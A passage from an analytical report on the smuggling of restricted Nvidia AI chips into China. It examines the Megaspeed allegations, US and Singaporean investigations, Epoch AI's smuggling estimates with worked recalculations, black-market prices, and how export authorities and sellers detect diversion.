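Megaspeed earned about a fifth of that. The simplest explanation is that much of the equipment arrived late in the year and was not yet in use, but revenue could also have been this low because the machines had gone elsewhere. Megaspeed's auditor gave the accounts an unqualified opinion, the most favourable kind, which is some evidence that the assets existed. However, an audit of accounts does not test compliance with export law.

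### Alibaba as customer and creditor

Megaspeed told Nvidia that its anchor customer was the Chinese technology company Alibaba, and lawfully provided Alibaba with computing power from servers it installed in Malaysia, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in Reporter World's *Nvidia chip network* (2026). If that is right, Nvidia knew from the start that a Chinese company would use much of what Megaspeed bought. The rules at the time did not require Nvidia to refuse the sale for that reason.

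Alibaba also had a financial interest in the equipment. In June 2024 Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, pledged IT and network equipment to Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company that Alibaba owns. The pledge gave Apex a claim on the equipment if Speedmatrix failed to meet certain obligations. Cheong and Liang (2026), in *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*, found the pledge in corporate records, which listed it as still active in November 2026.

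In May 2026, Culper Research, an American investment firm, alleged that Alibaba may have channelled billions of dollars through Apex to pay for Megaspeed's chips. Culper had bet against Nvidia's shares and stood to profit if investors believed the allegation. Such payments would explain how Megaspeed acquired so much equipment with so little cash, but so would ordinary supplier credit or advance payments from a large customer.

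Even if Alibaba financed the purchases, that would not show that any chips went to China. A company planning to rent computing power in Malaysia might well pay for the machines in advance and ask for security. But if Speedmatrix had defaulted and Apex had taken over restricted servers under the pledge, the transfer would probably have needed a US licence because Apex has a Chinese parent. Alibaba says that Apex has never diverted restricted chips.

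### The allegation that servers went to Shanghai

In the most specific public allegation, the Wall Street Journal reported that some of Megaspeed's servers in Malaysia went to Century Litong, a Shanghai technology company, in violation of US controls. Reporter World's summary also connects the companies through Huang and her husband, who set up a cloud-computing joint venture called Century Longteng in 2021. The venture was a key shareholder in Century Litong until 2024.

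The newspaper also linked Megaspeed to Li Ming, one of the men charged in Singapore's server fraud case. People familiar with the matter said Li took part in Megaspeed's major business decisions. A social media post from January 2023 described him as Century Longteng's chief strategy officer. Singapore's charges against Li do not mention Megaspeed. Eleven days before the newspaper's report, AsiaOne had described the fraud case as unrelated. Li's lawyers declined to comment.

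These connections make a route from Malaysia to Shanghai plausible, but shared shareholders and executives do not show that a particular server took it. The claim that servers did comes from unnamed sources. Serial numbers or shipping records would be much stronger evidence, but neither government has published any.

Physical inspections have produced ambiguous results. Cotton's letter says that US officials found restricted chips in their boxes at a Malaysian data centre. The chips might have been meant for onward shipment, but the data centre might equally have lacked the electricity, cooling or technicians to install them. The inspection does at least show that those chips had not gone to China by the time of the visit.

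### The US inquiry

The US government gave its own account in a joint statement published by the Department of Justice (2026) in mid-November. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, after its monitoring detected suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. Agents from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed that month and interviewed Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

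The New York Times investigation that prompted Cotton's letter made the case public in October 2025. Singapore's police confirmed the same month that they were investigating Megaspeed over suspected breaches of domestic law.

It attracted far more attention a year later. On 29 October 2026 the New York Times reported that US intelligence suspected Huang of spying for China and of steering advanced chips there through Megaspeed. Reuters could not verify the espionage allegations, and Beijing rejects them. In November the Financial Times described a network of companies linked to Huang and smuggling routes through several Southeast Asian countries. ChinaTechNews' *Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia as questions swirl about Megaspeed* (2026) reports that chips that reached China allegedly sold for several times their original price, but that nobody yet knows exactly how they travelled or how many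 there were. Nvidia's chief executive resigned on 12 November and returned to the post on 23 November.

According to 吳's *美商務部、司法部罕見聯合公布「Megaspeed」調查進度* (2026), The New York Times and Bloomberg reported that Commerce's Megaspeed investigation was paused or redirected after Nvidia's general counsel contacted officials in August 2025. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) attributes the pause to the Justice Department. The joint statement doesn't mention a pause and presents the handover as the next step after the site check.

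These accounts may both be true. Regulators commonly suspend their own inquiry when prosecutors take over, so that two sets of investigators do not interview the same witnesses. Such a handover would look like a pause to officials at Commerce even if prosecutors were still pursuing the case. However, prosecutors had not announced any charges seventeen months after the site check.

Singapore's investigation has also been inconclusive. Police looked into suspected false declarations about server purchases and found too little evidence that Huang had committed an offence. They barred her from returning to Singapore and are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people. Megaspeed says it runs a "legitimate and lawful business" and complies with US and local law.

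### The Entity List rule of 23 November 2026

On 23 November 2026, BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List, including Swiftdata, Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Thai company and Alibaba's subsidiary Apex. Sellers now need a licence to supply any of the seven with anything under US export jurisdiction, and BIS will review applications with a presumption of denial.

BIS based the decision on a "significant risk" of the companies "being or becoming involved" in diversion to unauthorised users. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that BIS did not say that diversion had occurred, which chips might have been involved or where they might have gone. This is a much lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. The agency can act on a risk, without a trial or hearing from the company first, because the list is meant to prevent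 future shipments. The listing is therefore evidence of what US officials suspect, but it adds no public evidence that chips reached China.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, questioned whether the rule could stop chip sales at all. Most AI chips are made in Taiwan, and BIS had left out a footnote it often uses to extend a listing to foreign-made goods. BIS replied that its existing rules already cover advanced chips made abroad. BIS seems to be right about AI chips, since the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing now applies worldwide. The footnote could still matter for less advanced foreign-made goods, which the existing rule may not cover.

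The US blacklisting of Megaspeed came late, after Nvidia had refused to sell to the company for seventeen months and a week after BIS announced a licence requirement for most shipments to Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. It still has some effect because, unlike Nvidia's "no sell" list, it binds every supplier, and it replaces case-by-case review with a presumption of denial. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *US blacklists Megaspeed* that listed companies also struggle to get spare parts and updates for equipment they already have. Over time, this could make Megaspeed's existing servers harder to run.

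Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed the Commerce Department for the delay, saying that other departments had pushed for the listing. President Trump defended the commerce secretary, saying he had been careful not to upset China. If that account is right, the delay was due partly to trade diplomacy and had little to do with the strength of the evidence.

### How the prosecutions compare

The Justice Department says it has charged seventeen people in six chip-smuggling investigations since January 2025. Three of its cases show how much the schemes vary in size and how much of each prosecutors have proved.

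| Case | Alleged period | Chips | Value | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hao Global, Texas | October 2024 to May 2025 | H100, H200 | at least $160 million | company and owner pleaded guilty, October 2025 |
| Florida exporters | 2023 to 2025 | A100; attempted H100 and H200 | $3.9 million received from China | four people charged, November 2025 |
| Super Micro servers | 2024 to 2025 | Nvidia AI chips in servers | $2.5 billion bought, at least $510 million of it allegedly sent to China in a few weeks | three people charged, March 2026 |
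| Megaspeed | 2023 to 2025 | H100 and GB200 among those it advertises | at least $4.6 billion imported | criminal investigation, no charges |

The Texas case has the firmest legal basis because the main defendants admitted guilt. Hao Global and its owner exported, or tried to export, H100s and H200s using paperwork that misdescribed the goods and their recipients. More than $50 million of the funding came from China. The Justice Department's December 2025 announcement dealt mainly with companies and warehouses in the United States, so closing the Southeast Asian route might not have stopped this scheme.

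In the Florida case, prosecutors allege that the defendants sent 400 A100s to China through Malaysia and Thailand, using a Tampa company that presented itself as a property business. They say law enforcement stopped two further deals, one for ten computers containing H100s and one for 50 standalone H200s.

The Super Micro case is many times larger. Prosecutors charged a co-founder of the American server maker and two other people over sales to a Southeast Asian company that bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. According to the indictment, at least $510 million worth of those servers went on to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro itself.

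In Singapore's prosecution, buyers allegedly lied to Super Micro and other sellers, whereas the American indictment accuses people who worked for or with the seller of helping the buyer. Stricter questions about end users can catch a dishonest customer, but they are much less useful if the seller's own staff help the customer answer them.

Among the largest cases in the table, the evidence is weaker where the amount is larger. Defendants have admitted to a scheme worth $160 million. Prosecutors have alleged diversion of at least $510 million, and the EarthMade case, at more than $300 million, also rests on allegations. Journalists have reported imports of $4.6 billion by Megaspeed, which nobody has charged. That figure covers everything its affiliates imported, including some hardware that lawfully served customers from Malaysia. Adding these totals would mix proven smuggling with purchases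 that may have been legal.

### The $4.6 billion importer and the universities

In September 2026 another investigation traced restricted chips to Chinese research institutions. Connor (2026), in *$4.6 billion NVIDIA importer linked to supply network*, describes a trade that ran through universities, Southeast Asian routes and opaque corporate networks. The value matches Bloomberg's figure for Megaspeed, so the importer is probably Megaspeed. If so, including both reports in a total of known cases would count the same $4.6 billion twice.

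The description also fits the research by C4ADS, which identified university purchases worth $1.7 million and shipments to Hong Kong and mainland China worth $13.4 million. If the two sums do not overlap, they make $15.1 million:

Traced to Chinese buyers or shipments: $15.1 million ÷ $4.6 billion ≈ 0.3%

The small percentage only compares scale, because C4ADS did not attribute all of those chips to the importer. Public tenders and trade data will miss most purchases by private companies, so the rest of the hardware did not necessarily stay in Southeast Asia. A link between a large importer and a supply network does not show that the network carried most of the importer's goods.

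The university purchases also show that restricted chips were still reaching Chinese institutions between July 2025 and January 2026, after the arrests in Singapore and after Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed. Some of these chips may have come from stock already in China.

### How the routes have shifted

Until BIS ended the sales in October 2023, Chinese companies could buy the A800 and H800 directly and had less reason to use intermediaries. The false statements alleged in Singapore began in November 2023, the month Megaspeed became an Nvidia partner. The timing suggests that buyers turned to third countries when the direct route closed, although demand for AI servers was also rising everywhere then.

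Singapore's police raided the server resellers in February 2025, and the 917-server transactions they have since described end that month. But the heaviest shipments alleged in the Super Micro case came that spring. Exporters then still expected to have to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule from 15 May, so both buyers and sellers had a reason to hurry.

In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring a permit to export or tranship advanced US chips. Cotton's letter says Megaspeed stopped ordering from Nvidia once Malaysian and Singaporean officials cracked down on smuggling that summer. But according to the Justice Department's timeline, Nvidia had already stopped selling to the company in June, which suggests a different explanation. Either way, pressure on a known buyer seems to have worked better than the general rules, which had allowed Megaspeed's orders for a year and a half.

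C4ADS found shipments through Vietnam and India as well as Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, so traders who lost one route already had others. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, has said that chips passed through Singapore to other countries, and that his government could not investigate everything that happened in those countries.

In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security responded with a licence requirement covering Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it describes as presenting a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Brazil's inclusion suggests that officials already expected the trade to move beyond Asia. Companies with an American parent are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. Nvidia went further and halted its shipments to Southeast Asia.

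Smugglers then began to look to Europe, according to *Chinese smugglers turn to Europe as Nvidia ends shipments to Southeast Asia* (Morales, 2026). The new licence requirement had disrupted the established route, and a shortage of AI chips in China threatened to slow development there. Europe has some of the attractions that Singapore and Malaysia had in 2023. It has many real data centres, and sellers can ship H100s to locally owned companies in most European countries without a US licence.

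This report appeared only three weeks after the rule, so it is good evidence of where smugglers are looking but not of how much they can move. New intermediaries need time to win suppliers' trust, and each additional border adds cost and another customs authority that might ask questions. BIS can extend the licence requirement to any country the commerce secretary designates. Doing so in Europe would be harder than in Southeast Asia, because it would impose paperwork and delays on the lawful data centres of some of Washington's closest allies.

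## How many restricted chips have been smuggled into China?

By the end of 2025, smugglers had probably brought restricted chips equivalent to several hundred thousand H100s into China. A defensible range is 200,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. The range is wide because researchers can count only the smuggling that someone has noticed and have to guess the rest. For comparison, a million compliant gaming and workstation cards would equal at most 300,000 H100s.

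### Why nobody can count the chips directly

Customs records miss many smuggled chips because smugglers lie on the forms. In June 2026 Malaysian customs officers announced that they had seized 72 server units, worth about US$13 million, at Kuala Lumpur's airport. The shipper had declared them as "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes a similar case from October, in which the papers listed the servers as electric components.

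Manufacturers' records also have gaps, because a manufacturer knows who first buys its chips but often not who buys them next. The think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS) argues in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that existing laws make detailed data hard to collect.

### The estimates of 2023 to 2025

CNAS (2023) guessed that hundreds of controlled AI chips, or perhaps a few thousand, would enter China that year. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) reports a far higher estimate for 2024. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist put the number between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000.

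Part of their evidence came from online shops. CNAS (2025) describes a search of three Chinese marketplaces that found 132 listings for controlled chips. Where sellers gave their stock, server listings offered about 1,200 chips on average and card listings about 400. Grunewald and Fist worked out a total stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. An even mix of the two kinds of listing would give about the same:

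132 × (1,200 + 400) ÷ 2 ≈ 106,000 chips

They call these data patchy and probably unreliable. A seller can advertise chips it does not have, and several brokers can advertise the same chips. The number of chips in stock on one date also does not show how many arrived during the year.

In July 2025 the Financial Times estimated that Chinese distributors had sold more than $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips in the three months after Washington restricted the H20. Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China* says the newspaper relied on company documents, people with direct knowledge and sales contracts, which are better evidence than advertisements. But some of the chips may have entered China before those three months, and a chip that one dealer sold to another could appear in two contracts. Multiplying the figure by four would give a poor annual estimate, because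 the H20 restriction had just pushed up demand.

### Epoch AI's estimate, step by step

The most detailed estimate comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), published in April. It gives a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines two estimates, one based on chips that left lawful supply chains and the other on sales inside China.

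For the first estimate, it listed the cases alleged in indictments and news reports. They add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases account for almost 90% of that:

| Case | H100-equivalents alleged diverted or missing |
|---|---|
| Super Micro servers | 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 111,000 |
| All others | about 30,000 |

Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but that Nvidia found servers with only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 may have gone to China, but they could also have been in storage or in transit. Epoch AI therefore allowed for anything from none to all of them having reached China. For the Super Micro case, it used a range from half to all of the alleged $2.5 billion of servers.

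Epoch AI then reduced the total because some allegations may be wrong, assuming that about 80% of the reporting is accurate. Finally, it divided by the share of smuggling that it thinks journalists and investigators have detected, about 25%. The middle of each range gives a rough version of the calculation:

Super Micro: 141,000 × 0.75 ≈ 106,000

Megaspeed: 111,000 × 0.5 ≈ 55,000

With the other cases: 106,000 + 55,000 + 30,000 = 191,000

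After the discount for accuracy: 191,000 × 0.8 ≈ 153,000

After allowing for undetected smuggling: 153,000 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000

Epoch AI's own median for this part is about 530,000. It differs from the shortcut's result because Epoch AI ran a simulation that repeatedly drew a random value for each uncertain number, while the shortcut uses only the middle values.

### Changing one assumption

The estimate depends most on the detection rate. Epoch AI based its figure of 25% partly on research into detection rates for tax evasion (about 25%) and corporate fraud (about 33%). It considers rates from 10% to 80% plausible, although it gives 60% as the upper end in one of its notes. The table repeats the rough calculation with different detection rates and amounts of missing Megaspeed hardware.

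| Share of smuggling detected | None of Megaspeed's missing chips reached China | Half did | All did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,090,000 | 1,530,000 | 1,970,000 |
| 25% | 430,000 | 610,000 | 790,000 |
| 50% | 220,000 | 310,000 | 390,000 |
| 80% | 140,000 | 190,000 | 250,000 |

There is a good reason to doubt a single rate for all cases. At 25%, every detected chip stands for three undetected ones. Since nearly all the detected chips come from two huge schemes, the calculation implies either several more schemes of that size or a vast number of small ones. A company that buys $2.5 billion of servers is much easier to notice than a dealer who moves a few dozen chips. If investigators had found half of the large-scale smuggling but only 10% of the rest, the total would be about 500,000:

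Large schemes: (106,000 + 55,000) × 0.8 ÷ 0.5 ≈ 258,000

Smaller schemes: 30,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.1 = 240,000

Epoch AI's further claim that the true total is "almost certain" to exceed 300,000 is too strong. Epoch's own 90% range starts at 290,000, and the known cases add up to only about half of 300,000 after it discounts doubtful allegations.

### Counting the sellers

Epoch AI's other estimate uses a method from CNAS that multiplies the number of Chinese vendors by the number of chips each sells in a year. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that said they sold the chips. Most deals they described were for dozens or hundreds of chips, though one vendor mentioned an order of 2,000.

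For 2024, Epoch AI used a range of 38 to 150 vendors and 204 to 12,000 chips per vendor. Values near the middle of those ranges, on a scale of multiples, give:

75 vendors × 1,600 chips = 120,000 chips

Multiplying the two ranges gives a total between about 7,800 and 1.8 million chips. Both extremes are unlikely, but the vendor evidence does little to narrow the range.

Some buyers bypass the dealers, so Epoch AI assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through intermediaries, which raised its estimate from 120,000 to about 146,000. At 57%, the low end of its range, the total would be about 210,000. The share passing through intermediaries may have fallen since then. ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026) summarises a June 2026 article in the Chinese outlet Leiphone, which reported that big technology companies were increasingly buying restricted B300s directly. A researcher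 who counted only dealers' sales in 2026 could therefore mistake a shift to direct buying for a fall in smuggling.

For 2024 and 2025 together, the vendor method gives a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI then averaged the simulated results of the two methods, which narrowed the range. The narrower range would be fully justified only if the two methods' errors were independent, but some of the same dealers and news reports appear in both.

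Epoch AI also compares its results with those of CNAS and Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk. The last row of the table is Epoch AI's conversion of the Financial Times figure.

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents | 90% range, H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 | 64,000–419,000 |
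| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 | 312,000 | 176,000–565,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 | 480,000 | 189,000–1,289,000 |
| Financial Times | three months of 2025 | 24,000 | 44,000 | none given |

The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent, because Zakaria started from the CNAS estimate and Epoch AI borrowed CNAS's vendor method. Epoch AI estimates that the number of smuggled chips rose by two thirds from 2024 to 2025, while their total computing power tripled because smugglers moved from the H100 generation to the much faster B200. Counting only chips would miss most of the growth in computing power.

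Epoch AI and ChinaTalk both calculate H100-equivalents from peak 8-bit speed, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. For the H100 and B200, this gives the same result as total processing performance (TPP). The B300 would count for more by TPP because it is especially fast at 4 bits. But it only began shipping in September 2025, so it can't have affected these totals much.

### Unexplained shipments

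Trade statistics offer a way to check smuggling estimates without guessing a detection rate, but a surge in imports does not by itself show smuggling. TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) reported that Malaysia imported $6.45 billion of graphics processors in the first four months of 2025, compared with $4.88 billion in all of 2024. Malaysia was building many data centres at the time, and buyers had reason to hurry before the AI Diffusion Rule's May deadline.

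A mismatch between Chinese and Malaysian trade records is more informative. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China (Juniewicz, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*). Smugglers would have good reason to hide the chips from Malaysian officials but less reason to hide them from Chinese officials, because selling the chips is legal in China.

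The $3.2 billion gap can be converted into H100-equivalents with the prices implied by two of Epoch AI's entries:

At the Super Micro price: $3.2 billion × 141,000 ÷ $2.5 billion ≈ 180,000

At the Financial Times price: $3.2 billion × 44,000 ÷ $1 billion ≈ 140,000

Part of the gap may have innocent explanations. If a Malaysian factory sells servers to a Hong Kong trader who sends them on to Shenzhen, Malaysia may record an export to Hong Kong while China records an import from Malaysia. Some of the servers may also have held unrestricted chips. But the gap covers only one route, and it would not include servers declared to Chinese customs as something other than servers. Adding the gap to the figures from the court cases could count many servers twice.

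### Black-market prices

Prices reflect how hard restricted chips are to get but don't measure how many have arrived. In 2024 there was little sign of scarcity. GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China* cited a Financial Times report that access to Nvidia's high-end chips cost less in China than in the United States.

Early in 2026, a server with eight B300s cost about 4 million yuan ($589,000) in China. By late April it cost about 7 million yuan ($1 million), according to four industry sources cited by Mathew in *Prices of Nvidia’s B300 server at $1 million in China*. TechSpot's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million* puts the price at more than 8 million yuan, based on Financial Times interviews with traders. In June, James (2026) reported in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* that the price of servers with five-year-old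 A100s had tripled to as much as $82,000.

In November, sellers in China were asking up to $3.4 million for B300 servers, five to six times the US price, according to *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026). This implies a US price of roughly $570,000 to $680,000. If the US price was about the same earlier in the year, a $1.1 million server would have cost less than twice as much in China as in the United States.

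A premium this large is strong evidence that buyers want far more B300s than smugglers can deliver. It does not show whether smugglers are delivering 5,000 or 50,000, because prices also depend on demand. The Standard's *Prices of Nvidias B300 server at US1 million in China* notes that some Chinese AI services were processing up to six or seven times as much text in February and March 2026 as in December, so prices could have doubled even if smuggling had increased. The Standard also cites uncertainty over H200 exports as a cause, and James mentions a Chinese customs freeze, so some of the premium may be due to Beijing's decisions.

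The November prices need extra caution because they are the highest asking prices. Meanwhile, according to *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026), sellers outside China were offering thousands of B300s they had intended for data centres serving Chinese customers, and rental prices in Asia dipped. If chips were plentiful outside China and extremely expensive inside it, the main obstacle was probably getting them across the border. The premium also creates a huge incentive to find new routes, since a smuggler who bought a server for $600,000 and sold it for $3.4 million would make $2.8 million before other costs.

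High prices also reduce the number of chips that a given sales figure represents. Epoch AI converted the $1 billion in sales reported by the Financial Times into about 24,000 chips. At $1 million per eight-chip server, $1 billion would buy 8,000 B300s, and at $3.4 million per server it would buy about 2,400.

### Can smuggled chips run a large data centre?

Nvidia has long played down chip smuggling. In 2025 it said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and called data centres built from smuggled products "a losing proposition", according to *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*. The company says it does not service or support unauthorised chips, according to TechChannel News' *Despite US curbs, $1b in Nvidia AI chips smuggled into China*.

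Evidence from the Hao Global case contradicts the statement about diversion. Epoch AI infers from the plea agreement that 1,776 of the company's chips probably reached China.

Nvidia's argument about support is stronger. Large clusters need spare parts, software updates and engineers who can find faults in thousands of connected chips. A buyer who can't return a broken board to Nvidia has to keep spares or hire one of China's repair shops, which adds cost and delay. This is a bigger problem for long training runs than for answering users' requests, because other servers can keep answering requests when one fails.

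But many buyers can get ready-made systems instead of having to "cobble together" their own. Engadget describes ready-built racks on the black market, and TechChannel News mentions plug-and-play B200 servers. Companies are unlikely to pay $1 million for a server without a warranty unless they expect it to work.

Even Nvidia's own checks may not stop a large order from being smuggled into China. Epoch AI quotes a news report about a broker called William, who arranged a $120 million order of about 2,400 chips for a Chinese electrical appliance company. The size of the order triggered a mandatory visit by Nvidia staff to check that the equipment was properly installed. If the chips later went to China, as Epoch AI's list of cases suggests, Nvidia had helped to check a system that it would have refused to support there.

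A cluster of that size would be very useful for running or fine-tuning models, but small for training a leading one. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, 2,400 H100s would need more than three years to reach the AI Diffusion Rule's threshold of 10^26 operations. Cutting that to a few months would take tens of thousands of connected chips, far more than any single order described here. Nvidia may be right about the largest training clusters, but the evidence contradicts any broader suggestion that smuggled chips are of little use.

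In October 2026 the Israeli security firm Lava said it had found 32 B300s through systems linked to the network of state-owned China Telecom, according to Liu in *Nvidia's Powerful B300 Chips Spotted on Chinese State-Owned Network*. Lava could not tell where the chips physically were, so they may have been outside China. Nvidia called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", as Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* reported. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up about 3% of the global stock of AI chips, but they would be roughly a third of China's computing power. Nvidia's description is therefore fair for the world as a whole but badly misleading for China.

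### A defensible range

The low estimate depends on how much weight to give the allegations against Megaspeed, which has not been charged. If none of its missing chips reached China and investigators have detected half of all smuggling, the total through 2025 is about 220,000 H100-equivalents. The Malaysian trade gap suggests 140,000 to 180,000 on a single route, so a total much below 200,000 would be hard to defend unless most of that gap has an innocent explanation.

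At the high end, a detection rate of 10% gives a total of about 1.5 million H100-equivalents if half of Megaspeed's missing chips reached China, close to Epoch AI's upper limit of 1.6 million. That would mean an enormous amount of smuggling escaped notice, but the evidence cannot rule it out. The most likely total is between 500,000 and 660,000. The lower figure comes from using separate detection rates for large and small schemes, and the higher one is Epoch AI's estimate. The full range of 200,000 to 1.6 million covers only chips that physically entered China by the end of 2025.

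## Can the US government and the sellers detect diversion?

US officials and sellers can detect diversion, but often only after the servers are gone, because nobody tracks a server from the factory to its rack. Each company along the route knows its own customer but little about the buyer after that. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can send people to check, but it had only 25 enforcement officials abroad in mid-2026. Congress is considering a bill under which the chips themselves could be used to help verify their location.

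### From the factory to the rack

Suppose a company in Malaysia orders a server with eight restricted chips through a reseller, and a factory in Taiwan builds it. Nvidia designed the chips and knows which server maker bought them, but it may never learn the final buyer's name. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), users buy from Nvidia, from server makers such as Dell and Super Micro, or from resellers. The resellers are small, numerous and spread around the world, and a few large distributors supply them.

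The server maker is better placed to detect diversion if it deals with the user directly. It can notice that an order is far too large for the buyer's business, or that the machine would not suit the stated site. BIS calls such signs "red flags", and a seller who sees one has to ask questions. The seller also must not "self-blind", for instance by telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing how they will use the goods.

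A distributor knows less about where its goods end up because it mostly sells to resellers and rarely meets the user. It also has little legal reason to investigate, since a seller is usually liable for a later resale only if it knew the reseller planned to divert the goods. The reseller is liable under US law even if it is foreign, but punishing a foreign reseller may require extradition.

Anyone exporting a server from the United States must first file its details electronically, and BIS can search those filings. A server shipped straight from Taiwan to Malaysia doesn't pass through the United States, so there is no such filing. Malaysian customs officers see only what the shipper declares, unless they open the box.

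US authorities have also hidden location trackers in some shipments, according to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025), which cites Reuters. Harapan Daily's *U.S. embeds location tracking devices in AI chip shipments* reports that they do this only with selected shipments already under investigation. Trackers can therefore help prove that a suspected route is being used, but they won't uncover new routes.

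Once a server should have been installed, a US officer can visit and check serial numbers, but needs a list of the machines that should be there. BIS's licence and export records show what a buyer has received over time, but not what it still has, and BIS does not generally require buyers to keep inventory logs. Data centres that BIS has approved in advance as "validated end users" must keep these logs and report twice a year.

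A dishonest buyer can also deceive inspectors during a site visit. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants put labels and serial-number stickers on non-working replica servers after sending the real ones to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the data centre's local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors verify their hosts' identities and test whether the machines work.

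A data centre's staff are best placed to detect diversion, because they routinely monitor each chip's power use and temperature and would soon notice if one vanished. But the operator may be the smuggler, or the server may never have reached the building. An outside count can still show that chips are missing, as Nvidia's count at Megaspeed's sites did, but not where they are.

### BIS's staff and budget

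The head of BIS gave Congress current numbers in July 2026, in testimony published as *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026). The agency-wide total comes from Mondaq's *BIS seeks significant funding increase for FY 2027*.

| | Fiscal year 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement posts | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials abroad | 25 | 65 |
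| Whole agency's budget | $235 million | $450 million |

Kessler said the officials had "more cases and leads than they can handle". The number of export control officers abroad seems to have grown recently, because Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) reported 12 in June 2025. Congress's auditor, the GAO, found that BIS had no long-term plan for how many staff it needs.

These people cover far more than AI chips. The large penalties Kessler listed concerned chipmaking equipment, chip-design software and car electronics. Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to October 2026 averaged about $53 million an hour, so the company took in as much as BIS's yearly enforcement budget in less than two and a half hours.

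Malaysia's imports give a more direct comparison. It bought $6.45 billion of graphics processors in the first four months of 2025. At the price per server in the alleged Kuala Lumpur deal, that would be:

Servers: $6.45 billion ÷ $281,000 ≈ 23,000

Servers per BIS official abroad: 23,000 ÷ 25 ≈ 920

That is four months of trade with a single country. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* concludes that BIS's lack of resources has made a crackdown on smuggling "almost impossible". This is too strong, given the prosecutions since January 2025, but those cases do not show that BIS can monitor ordinary trade.

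Officers can detect diversion by checking a random sample of chips instead of counting every one. If a buyer of 1,000 chips has sent 100 of them to China and an inspector asks to see 20 chosen at random, the chance that at least one is missing is about 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰).

Avellar and Grunewald suggest checking for diversion without a visit. BIS would name particular chips and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby US embassy or similar office. Data centres already replace broken chips, about nine a year for every 2,000 in one study, so the extra work would be small. But BIS would need a central register of chips and owners, and the embassies would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a fake.

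### Nvidia's checks on its customers

Nvidia became stricter in 2026. Morales (2026) reported in July that pressure from Washington had led the company to cut its list of authorized customers in Asia, send out field inspectors and telephone customers to check that their businesses were genuine.

Such checks should catch a company that has no real business, but they are less useful against one that runs a real data centre and plans to sell its servers later. Nvidia's site visit, for instance, may not have kept the broker William's chips out of China.

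According to *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026), US officials reportedly pointed out gaps in Nvidia's due diligence in early October. The criticism may have concerned sales from before the summer, so it does not prove that the new checks failed. Megaspeed's alleged indirect purchases through Inspur show one gap, which is that phoning direct customers will not uncover a buyer they have not named.

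Nvidia announced wider export-control and national-security programmes on 30 November (Dille, 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*). Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to testify before Congress that week. Nvidia would probably lose few sales by being strict, because demand for its chips exceeds supply and another customer will usually buy those it refuses to sell to a suspicious buyer.

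### The form at the shop counter

In autumn 2026 the American retailer Micro Center began requiring RTX 5090 buyers to show photo identification, say where they would install the card and sign a promise to keep it in the United States, Morales (2026) reported in *Micro Center requires photo ID and signed no-export pledge*.

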